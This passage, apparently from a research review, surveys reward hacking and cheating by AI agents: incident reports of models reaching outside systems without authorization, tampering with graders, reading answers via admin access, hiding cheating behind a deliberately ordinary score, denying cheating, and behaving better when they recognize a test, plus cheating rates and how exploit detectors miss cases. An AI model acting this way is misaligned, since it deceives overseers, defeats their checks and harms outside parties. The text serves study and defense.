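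The earlier experiment gives that idea some support. Anthropic varied what the training instructions said about reward hacking, and The Decoder reports that strict prohibitions made models more likely to sabotage and lie. A likely explanation is that a model rewarded for cheating despite a prohibition also learns that breaking rules is rewarded.

This complicates the finding by Ludwig and colleagues that telling models to write original solutions greatly reduced shortcuts. They gave that instruction to models that had finished training. During training, the same instruction could make matters worse if the grader still rewards the copies that models produce despite it. A developer would need to fix the grader first, or at least not rely on the instruction alone.

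### Incidents and system cards

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data, called a flag, from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations.

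In such a test, the flag is a reference answer that the agent must match exactly. If the grader checks nothing else, an agent earns the same score however it obtains the flag. So the score alone was not enough to detect the problem, though the grading method does not explain why the model behaved as it did.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four other cases, in which the company's models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. An evaluation partner had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. Anthropic's checks before release had not indicated misalignment this severe. Anthropic has since renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behavior. It suspects that updated environments explain an improvement it measured,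 though it calls this a hypothesis.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low rather than very low", because the incidents had made the company less certain.

More direct evidence about reference answers comes from the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of that card, lists five cases from tests of whether the model would deliberately underperform. In two, the model altered the scoring system so that it always returned a perfect score. In two others, it used methods it had recognized as unfair, such as reading the correct answers with administrator access. In the last, it got a near-perfect result by obvious cheating but submitted a less suspicious one.

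These cases confirm that a frontier model sometimes takes a reference answer that the designers meant to withhold. They don't show how often this happens, and they come from tests of dangerous capabilities rather than ordinary training. The last case also shows that METR's method of looking for unusually high scores would miss cheating that produces an ordinary score.

### The December 2026 figures on cheating

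In December 2026, several news outlets reported that newer models cheat less. Cawley (2026) reported in TechRadar that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks (*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*). The study behind the reports is part of the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by Gray Swan, an AI security startup.

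Gray Swan tested 20 models and counted the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. These are some of the results, with the figures for the Claude models and Grok from InternetUA:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
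|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but the order of the best models is less certain. A model would average 0.8% over 25 scenarios if it cheated in one-fifth of its runs on a single scenario and never on the others. The figures are also better evidence of differences between developers than of progress over time. Google's Gemini 4 models did much better than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but they may differ in size and purpose as well as age.

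Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broader than copying. According to Faisal, it covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Taking a hidden reference could count as crossing a boundary, but a low overall cheating rate does not prove that a model would not take one.

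Other tests give different rates. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* includes tasks where an agent can skip a verification step or infer the answer from information stored near the task. Across 13 models, the rate of such exploits ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek-R1 model. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (July 2026), Constantin reported that all five models in a set of cybersecurity tests had cheated and that most denied it when asked.

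A model might also behave better because it recognizes a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that deliberately gave it an opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%.

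The experiment took a couple of days and tested one change to one environment. peralice calls it very tentative, and it does not show that Fable 5.2 recognized Gray Swan's scenarios. Gray Swan keeps those scenarios private, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training, but a model could still notice that a scenario looks artificial. On a broader benchmark that peralice helped develop, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although Gray Swan gave them the same score.

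Anthropic's own audits also suggest that recognizing a test affects a model's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions. In 43% of audit transcripts, researchers' tools linked the model's internal awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. The essay points out that the card does not report whether these choices made the model look safer or by how much, so nobody outside the company can correct for the effect.

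### Finding exploits in long logs

When developers can't tell from the output whether a model copied, they have to examine how the model produced it. This can work well on short programming problems. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents easy opportunities to write test answers into their code or edit the test files. A language-model judge was highly effective at spotting clear cases, and adding hidden tests improved detection very little.

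Exploits are harder to detect in long logs. On HackBench, a benchmark Meta released in October 2026, the best F1 for finding exploits was 64.88 out of 100. If precision and recall were equal at that level, the detector would miss about 35 of every 100 exploits, and about 35 of every 100 alerts would be false. A developer who automatically withheld rewards from flagged runs would punish many honest runs and still reward about a third of the cheats. As METR had warned, such a penalty might also teach the model to cheat in ways the detector misses. A detector like this is more useful for deciding which logs a person should read.

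A reviewer has to read the model's code as well as its explanation, because the explanation is not reliable. In peralice's tests, the numbers in Fable 5.2's explanations sometimes differed slightly from those in its code, but enough to change what the solution did. The explanations were so convincing that peralice at first took the grader's correct alerts for mistakes.

Anthropic's search for security incidents gives an idea of the scale. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some that also had internet access. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as web addresses and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this first stage flagged, just under 2%. The review found the four known incidents and no others as severe. Internet access leaves fairly distinctive traces, but a model can recall a fix without running any commands, so a search for copied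 answers would need a different first stage.

### What the protections cost

A developer can avoid similarity scores by rewarding only answers that pass a test, but this gives up partial credit. If a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts and training uses groups of 16, every attempt fails in 72% of groups (0.98¹⁶), and the model learns nothing from those groups. With groups of 34, about half would still contain no success.

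The developer could instead keep the similarity score and withhold the reward from exact matches. This would also penalize answers that match the reference without being copied from it, which are common when a task has an obvious answer. For example, if 300 exact matches are honest and 20 are copies, the rule would penalize 15 honest answers for each copy.

Cleaning up the environments avoids both problems, because an honest match keeps its reward and a copy becomes harder to obtain. But someone has to find the flaws first. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, sorted the flaws behind past exploits of agent benchmarks into eight recurring patterns. They turned these into a checklist for designers and built BenchJack, a system that directs coding agents to look for possible exploits. Automation should make it less work to audit many environments, but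 an audit based on past exploits may miss new ones.

Cheating can also spread if agents see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

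Rejecting a cheat did little to prevent more cheating. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. The cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record.

These agents copied from each other rather than from a reference, and the changes came from what they had read, not from a reward. But in a training environment with a shared record, both reading and reward could cause such changes. If one agent found a leaked solution and posted it, the others would have both an example of cheating and the answer. Giving the first agent zero reward would leave the post in place, so the developer would also have to delete it.
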